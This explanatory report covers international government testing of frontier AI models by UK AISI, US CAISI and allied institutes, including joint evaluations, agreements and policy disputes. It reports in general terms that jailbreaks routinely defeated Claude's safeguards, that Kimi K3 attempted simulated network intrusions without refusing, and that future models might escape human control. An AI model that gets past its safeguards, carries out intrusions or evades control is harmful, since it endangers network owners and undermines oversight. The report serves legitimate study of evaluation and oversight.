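# International cooperation on frontier AI testing under governments sceptical of regulation

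## Who tests frontier AI models, and what sceptical governments object to

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models test them before release, and since 2023 several governments have also tested them through specialist public institutes. The first two were Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both belong to a ten-member group that has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) since December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya,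 South Korea and Singapore.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, also opposes much of what other governments want to add to testing, including licences and international oversight bodies. The two institutes have still continued testing, sometimes together, and an American administration hostile to regulation has expanded its own testing programme.

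### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One task, "The Last Ones", was built by UK AISI and simulates a break-in to a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The path from a first foothold to control of the whole network has 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

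The model works as an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It issues a command, reads what the network returns and chooses the next command. The testers stop each attempt after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and count the steps completed. In this case they ran ten attempts. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.) Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models in earlier tests.

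The testers ran the American models with their safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help, switched off. They did this because they cannot measure how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to start one. The public versions keep their safeguards on, so the figure of 28.5 steps describes what someone could do after defeating the safeguards, and an ordinary subscriber would get much less. The figure does not measure how well safeguards hold. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations throughout the evaluation.

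Outside testers usually need the developer's help to switch off a model's safeguards, and they always need it to test a model before release ("pre-deployment testing"). Limited access makes the results less reliable. Kimi K3 had come out a week before the two institutes published their assessment, and because of how it was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and NIST gave the estimate a wider margin of error than the figures for other models.

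Any such score depends partly on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that an evaluation shows what a model can do at the level relevant to the test. The token limit is one of those settings. UK AISI had run the same simulation on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to complete it at all. Its performance was still rising when it reached the token limit, and the testers expected it to get further with a higher one. Two institutes that set different limits could therefore publish different but accurate scores for the same model.

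The other idea is construct validity, or how well an evaluation measures what it claims to measure. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off an alarm, so UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Failures need the same care. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

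### Why governments test, and why they do it together

Developers run these evaluations themselves, and they know their own models better than any outsider. A government still has reasons to run its own. A company that earns money from a release has a conflict of interest when it reports that the release is safe enough. It also has less reason to run its rivals' models through the same 32 steps, as the two institutes did with a Chinese model and several American ones. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, which suggests that government testing adds something to the developers' own.

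Governments also hold classified information about what makes a cyberattack or a biological weapon practical, and a company cannot write a test around facts its staff may not see. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the US government, through which evaluators give feedback on national security risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI's arrangements with companies allow for testing in classified settings. Governments can also act on what they learn from testing. UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results with advice to British organisations on basic cyber defences, and pointed them to the National Cyber Security Centre.

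No single government has all the access to developers, expertise and classified knowledge that testing frontier models requires. Most frontier models come from a few companies in the United States, so CAISI is close to the developers while the other institutes depend on foreign firms. China's developers are the nearest competitors. UK AISI reports that in its cyber tests, leading open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Some of the testing expertise is in Britain, which produced Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, and the simulated network on which CAISI helped to measure Kimi K3. Each country's own agencies hold its classified knowledge.

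Developers also have an interest in cooperation, though the evidence is indirect. Evaluations take up engineers' time in the weeks before a launch, and a firm would presumably prefer one request to ten similar ones from ten institutes. Within the US government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but there is no equivalent between governments. Without one, the way to avoid duplicate work is for one institute to rely on another's results. It can do so only if it knows how the other obtained them, including which safeguards were off, how large the token budget was, and what counted as a completed step.

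### Six forms of cooperation

The widest form of cooperation is the multilateral Network, whose members meet, share and compare testing methods, and agree on guidance. They completed their first document on best practice in 2026. Membership does not in itself give an institute access to a model to test.

An agreement between two governments can allow closer cooperation than one among many, because allies may share findings with each other that they would not share with a larger group. Britain and the United States signed one on AI testing in April 2024. Such agreements also suit governments that distrust each other, provided the commitments are limited. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue with China in which the two sides would share practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com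 (2026) noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

Institutes get access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluation before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

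In a joint test, such as the Kimi K3 assessment, institutes examine a model together and publish one finding. In a joint testing exercise, several Network members run the same evaluations and compare their methods as well as their results. A fifth form is the shared tool or method, such as Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. Because Inspect is open source, an institute can keep using it after relations between governments worsen, which is not true of a company agreement or a joint test.

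The last form of cooperation is the shared warning, in which one institute or government tells others what a test has found so that they can prepare. The difficulty is deciding how much to tell them. Canada's institute has argued for the greatest possible openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for material such as chemical, biological or cyber datasets that would help an attacker or leak into the training of future models. A warning that follows this approach lets other governments judge how seriously to take a finding, but they may be unable to reproduce it.

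### Four things a government may oppose

A government sceptical of regulation may oppose binding duties, licensing, a global governance body, or testing itself. It can consistently reject the first three and still want a lot of testing, because testing produces information without changing who decides whether to release a model. A binding duty requires a developer to do something, such as run tests or report incidents, or face a penalty. Licensing goes further by barring the release of a model until an authority approves it. A global governance body takes some authority away from national governments.

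In the United States, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before wider release, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the final order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

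American officials object just as firmly to global bodies. In a June 2026 speech covered in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued that governments should see AI "through the lens of opportunity" and as a source of growth. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that by September the White House was planning to press the other members of the G20, the forum of large economies, not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. None of these objections is to testing itself. Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the voluntary tests are, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

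Britain is more willing to support AI regulation internationally than it has so far been at home. In October 2026 its government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to press reports collected in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). But Parliament has not given UK AISI the power to compel a developer to share a model.

Japan is moving from encouraging AI companies towards imposing duties on them. Its AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the technology and gives the state only weak powers to investigate and advise. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. An earlier draft of the outline, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象*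 (2026), would also require reports to the state on models that could aid cyberattacks or terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. It would cover foreign companies and penalise only companies that ignore an order or a demand for a report. The European Union's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, though it does not require a licence before release.

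The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which leaders and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, recognises a role for the Network in making results comparable, and supports early-warning systems. Britain and Japan signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the American companies whose models the institutes most want to test, did sign.

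### Access without legal power

An institute with no legal power needs developers to give it access and its own government to let it cooperate with institutes abroad. In return, developers get expert testing at public expense and findings they can use to improve a product before customers see it. But a developer that dislikes an institute's conclusions can be less forthcoming with its next model, and the institute's staff know that when they decide what to publish.

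Governments can change what an institute does without closing it. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The government of the country where developers are based can also influence testing by a foreign institute. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given on the American side: "Because they're American companies". UK AISI's access resumed after 17 days.

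The companies had been sharing their models with UK AISI voluntarily, so a request from Washington was enough to interrupt the arrangement. A British law compelling access might not have helped British testers. It could bind a company that sells its models in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce for an unreleased model on servers in the United States. A developer given opposite instructions by London and Washington would also have strong reasons to obey its home government.

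## 2023 to January 2025: the first institutes, agreements and joint tests

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023, when the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in the external testing of frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely, and to work towards common methods and eventually common standards.

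This plan gave the leading role to the country where a model is developed, which for most frontier models means the United States. The statement also kept each government responsible for protecting its own citizens from models used on its territory, so Britain had grounds to run its own tests. The participants did not settle who would go first if two governments wanted to test the same unreleased model. This gap mattered when the White House delayed UK AISI's access in September 2026.

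Accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. In the chair's statement they recognise the importance of working with governments on testing, but British ministers told the UK Parliament that companies had committed to let the new institute test models before deployment. In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before release, and that only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, took this in its newsletter as a sign that the commitments had fallen through. Politico may have missed some tests, since developers and institutes usually keep work on unreleased models confidential.

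### What the first institutes could do

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the British government announced in April 2023. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), tasked it with testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government reasoned that the companies building advanced models did most of the evaluations themselves, with no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

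The same document said that UK AISI "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions about release. Its access to models depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Leading companies had promised the taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. The government made firmer commitments on funding. It had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce, and it promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. UK AISI also received priority access to public computing facilities, including a new supercomputer in Bristol.

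CAISI, then known as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), followed from an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed a few days before the summit. Its mandate was closer to the usual work of NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its tasks as developing standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, providing testing environments for researchers, and evaluating the most advanced models. The department named UK AISI as a partner from the start.

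The American institute began with much less money than the British one. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* put its initial funding for the 2024 fiscal year at $10 million, while the Senate Democrats' *Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding To Establish A U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* said "up to" $10 million. That year Congress also cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group that wanted more funding, blamed the cut for major operational problems in NIST's AI work. The United States had most of the developers but the poorer institute, which gave it a practical reason to work with the British one.

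### The US–UK memorandum, clause by clause

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The British government published the memorandum's key elements the next day in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The opening clause commits the institutes to an "interoperable" programme of work, meaning roughly that each should be able to use the other's methods and findings.

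The clauses on testing are the most concrete. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation methods, infrastructure and procedures, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a cautious choice, because they could test such a model without negotiating early access with its developer.

They also intended to collaborate on technical research, partly to bring the two countries' policies on AI safety and security closer together. The British summary mentions only an intention to "explore" staff exchanges, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists personnel exchanges among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities.

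The clause on information sharing is the broadest and has the most important restriction. The institutes intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. Contracts matter because much of what an institute knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer under agreed terms. If those terms forbid sharing something with a foreign government, the memorandum does not override them.

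In the remaining clauses, the two governments said they would develop similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for safety testing. Two weeks later, Donelan told the UK Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (*UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

The public summary creates no legal duty. It lists activities the partners "intend" to carry out, with no deadline, budget or procedure for settling disputes. The partners left new areas of cooperation for later discussion. These terms let them start work at once, but also made it easy for either to stop.

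### The company agreements of August 2024

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, quotes Anthropic's statement that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of the first model of that name and shared its findings with the American institute. The post suggests that the testers may have had only shallow access. Anthropic had described its techniques for stopping the model from refusing as internal, so UK AISI may have tested a model that could still refuse harmful requests, and may have underestimated the model's capabilities.

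CAISI obtained its own access on 29 August 2024, when it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. The parties later renegotiated them under the Trump administration.

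Under these American arrangements, CAISI planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with UK AISI. A developer could then get one set of comments instead of two, and British specialists could influence models they might not have obtained by themselves. But NIST presented this as the American institute's plan, and its announcement gave UK AISI no access rights of its own.

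### Two joint pre-deployment tests

In the autumn of 2024 the institutes went beyond the public-model test in their memorandum and examined two unreleased models: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before release. They published the Claude results on 19 November and the o1 results on 18 December.

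The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests, then worked together on methods and on what the findings meant. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the testing as "parallel". The tests of Claude covered biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. The tests of o1 left out safeguards; the version the institutes received did not yet have all the protections planned for the public model.

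The work combined automatically marked questions, tasks the model carried out as an agent, and close examination by specialists. For example, UK AISI's cyber experts took tasks that Claude had failed and gave it hints, or corrected its course when it got stuck, to find out how much human help it needed. According to the technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the tests on a separate set of practice tasks, read the results for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted prompts and software before the full run. This process, called capability elicitation, takes time, and the institutes had what they called a "limited period" of access. NIST's summaries of the two tests do not give the number of days.

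The scores below are of historical interest, because later models have far exceeded them. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack, which was well beyond any task the institutes set for these models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. "Apprentice level" means the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

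The figures for Claude come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and those for o1 from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. In the cyber tests, they counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

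| Test and institute | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US)* | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

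*On this scale, 0% means no improvement and 100% the most that humans had achieved.

The two institutes got opposite results for o1 on cyber tasks. On the American challenges, o1 beat every comparison model and solved three cryptography problems that none of the others could. On the British apprentice-level tasks, it was ten points behind. The American institute used only public competition problems, while 32 of UK AISI's 47 tasks were private and so less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. This is a good argument for having two institutes, since either alone would have published a more one-sided picture of o1.

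Small samples are another reason for caution. The upgraded Claude scored 36 percent on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks in the November report and 46 percent in the December one. There were 14 such tasks in November and 13 in December, so a rise from five solved tasks to six would account for the difference. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also gives two figures for o1's own apprentice-level score, 46 percent in the opening summary and 36 percent in the detailed results. NIST used the lower figure.

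In biology, CAISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did clearly worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as the experts on reading tables. When given programming tools, it did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also assessed biology in both exercises but chose not to publish its findings, so outsiders cannot compare the two institutes' results in this most sensitive area.

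CAISI tested Claude's safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks" (prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse), and most of them worked. UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

The institutes stressed that their results did not show whether either model was safe to release. They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, and they expected users to find better techniques after release. They had also tuned their software particularly for Claude, which could have put the other models at a disadvantage. The early version of o1 they tested made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. Staff added simple ways for it to recover, but a version without these faults might have scored higher.

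For the cyber part of the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts for CAISI. CAISI had also rebuilt the public challenges to run on Inspect, the British testing software, so by the end of 2024 the two institutes were sharing software as well as publishing joint reports.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

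On 21 May 2024, at a second AI summit in Seoul, the ten countries and the European Union that had joined the Bletchley testing session adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. Possible steps included monitoring incidents and, where the governments judged it appropriate, exchanging information about models and building evaluations and datasets together. A UK government press release used stronger language, describing the countries as committed to launching the network.

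The founding members differed slightly from the countries that had met in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not founding members, although the European Union represented them indirectly. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the final member in September.

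The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. In their mission statement, they described themselves as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at different stages of development. They also announced the findings of a pilot joint testing exercise and six principles for assessing risk, among them that assessments should be transparent and reproducible.

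None of this obliged a member to change its laws or accept another's results. That made it easier for the European Union, which already had an AI law, to join the same network as governments that had no plans for one. According to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the United States also hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", a reason that a government wary of regulation could accept. The United States announced the TRAINS Taskforce at the same event, so national security was part of CAISI's work before the change of administration.

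When the Network launched, NIST announced no permanent secretariat or common budget for it, and the members had yet to discuss its governance, structure and how often to meet. The launch included more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but governments and philanthropic organisations were to spend it through their own programmes.

Some outside researchers worried that the Network might spread its limited effort across too many topics. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to choose urgent topics that suited the institutes' skills and on which they could achieve more together than separately. It particularly suggested seeking consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. The Network could recommend such practices but could not require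 companies to adopt them. Critics of the Bletchley commitments had already pointed to the same weakness in voluntary access.

Much of the arrangement also depended on the American government, which chaired the Network and had the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Donald Trump had won the presidential election about two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and the administration that organised the meeting had two months left in office.

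## January 2025 to February 2026: the United States rejects global rules and keeps testing

Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump repealed the Biden executive order on AI that had preceded the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. He then ordered agencies to roll back policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", as quoted in The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. The Commerce Department kept the institute open but announced no new mandate for it until June.

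### Paris and the renaming of the British institute

Vice President Vance explained the new policy more fully to other governments on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He wanted international rules that would foster AI technology rather than strangle it, and said that America did not want to act alone.

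Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, many observers put the American refusal down partly to the wording on diversity and inclusivity. A British spokesperson quoted in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions" of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government could disagree with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed Britain's decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

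Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, with a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

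Good evidence supports their account. The institute had tested models for biological and cyber risks in 2024, and Kyle's explanation to legislators, printed in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), still included the possibility of danger "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the defence partnership more seriously. It saw the government turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which it believed carried their own security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

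The British government announced a second agreement the same day, to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement came from a separate government unit, but it made Anthropic a partner in the government's plans for growth while UK AISI was testing the company's models. That gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the company, although there is no sign that it affected a test.

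### What changed in the American mandate

The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce issued its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified as national security. He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, but also that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory".

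The statement's list of functions is clearer than the rhetoric. The table compares that list with what the institute had been doing since 2023.

| Function | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Kept, and extended to agreements with private evaluators |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of cyber and biological skills, among others | Kept: unclassified tests focused on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
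| Standards | Standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content | Voluntary standards and guidance on security; authentication is not on the list |
| Work with other agencies | TRAINS Taskforce on national security | Kept, with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies named |
| Foreign models | No separate task in the founding announcement | Added: capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
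| Work abroad | Chairing the Network and seeking compatible methods | Added: opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of AI standards |

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old office as defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. The new mandate dropped the word "safety" and most of that work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie nevertheless saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao argued a month later that the change marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

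The table mostly supports MacKenzie on testing, since the same institute continued to test for the same main dangers under the same kind of voluntary agreement. Carvao's reading fits the last two rows better. The last row also complicates cooperation, because an office that compares test methods with foreign institutes now has the job of resisting their governments' regulations too. The European Union, which belongs to the Network and has an AI law to enforce, has an obvious reason to be careful about what it shares with that office.

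The word "demonstrable" could also narrow the tests. Evaluators can show that a current model helps with a cyberattack, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape human control. Kyle's statement was broad enough to include loss of control, while Lutnick's did not mention it.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House gave CAISI more to do in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the administration's argument that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The administration also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws.

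The plan still calls for more testing, and puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. CAISI is to work with the models' developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The rationale is that American models are the most capable, so the dangers found in them are a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

The plan also gave CAISI tasks that were not on Lutnick's list: helping other agencies write their own evaluations, holding meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year, and joining research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on keeping AI systems under control. The administration admitted that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", which could make it risky to rely on them in defence. The research programme therefore covered some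 of the concerns that the phrase "demonstrable risks" seemed to leave out.

The plan also suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but its findings could lead to new rules if they revealed a risk that an existing regulator had the power to address. Testing is therefore more closely tied to regulation than the administration's language suggests.

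### The case against global rules, and the replies

Vance's main economic argument was that early rules favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more business than start-ups can. As an example, he said that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, smaller firms had to pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. In a later passage, recorded on Dailymotion, he added that the people who ask for safety regulation are often those who already lead the market, and that governments should ask whom such a rule would benefit.

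This is a serious objection to a broad AI law, but a weaker one to duties that cover only the most capable models, since very few start-ups can afford to train such a model. Voluntary testing can also favour large firms, because they have more staff to work with an institute and more influence over the terms.

Some people share Vance's worry about concentrated power but see it as a reason for international rules. In September 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council that advanced AI could put too much economic, political or military power in a few hands. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he wanted governments to have substantial visibility into, and control over, AI development. Sierra Leone's foreign minister argued at the same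 meeting that the world needs a global framework because a few countries and companies hold so much of the technology.

President Macron disagreed with Vance in Paris, saying that AI needs rules "to move forward". The Americans later conceded part of this. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the White House science adviser named lack of trust as one of two main limits on the use of AI in the United States, and said that policy frameworks, including regulation, were necessary to earn that trust. He wanted rules for particular uses and sectors, built from existing ones. Such rules suit a medical or banking product, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose model before release, when the institutes most want to test it but nobody has yet chosen its uses.

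The sceptics object to foreign regulators partly over sovereignty and partly over trade. Vance said some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept it. Lutnick then made resisting such rules part of CAISI's job. If a company builds one version of a model for the whole world, a strict rule in one large market can also change the model Americans use, even though they had no vote on the rule.

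Foreign governments can reply that their own citizens use these models. Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people on America's leading AI platforms were outside the United States. He also insisted that AI governance "must be local", which would seem to let a European or Indian parliament set terms for AI sold in its own country. Kyle held that Britain had to scrutinise every model regardless of where it came from, while giving American companies credit for taking security seriously. The dispute is then about how far a local rule may reach, and neither Vance nor Kratsios gave a test for deciding that.

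US officials opposed global bodies more absolutely. Speaking after Bengio at the Security Council on 24 September 2025, Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes tyrannical uses of AI more likely. In a statement to the UN committee on disarmament that autumn, the US government called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted how much the American tone had changed.

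The Action Plan had complained more specifically of burdensome regulations and vague "codes of conduct" from bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G20, and of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The concern about rivals had some basis, since China's representative told the Security Council that the UN should play the central role in governing AI and recalled that his country had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation.

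Global bodies also move more slowly than the technology. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bengio told the Security Council that, if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years. The Dialogue would meet only about five times in that period.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered that countries had managed dangerous technologies before by agreeing on nuclear arms control and aviation safety. He presented the panel and the dialogue as ways to connect science with policy and give every country a seat. Neither had the centralised control Kratsios rejected. Bengio accepted that rival states may not trust each other, so he called for research into technical ways to verify that each side keeps an agreement.

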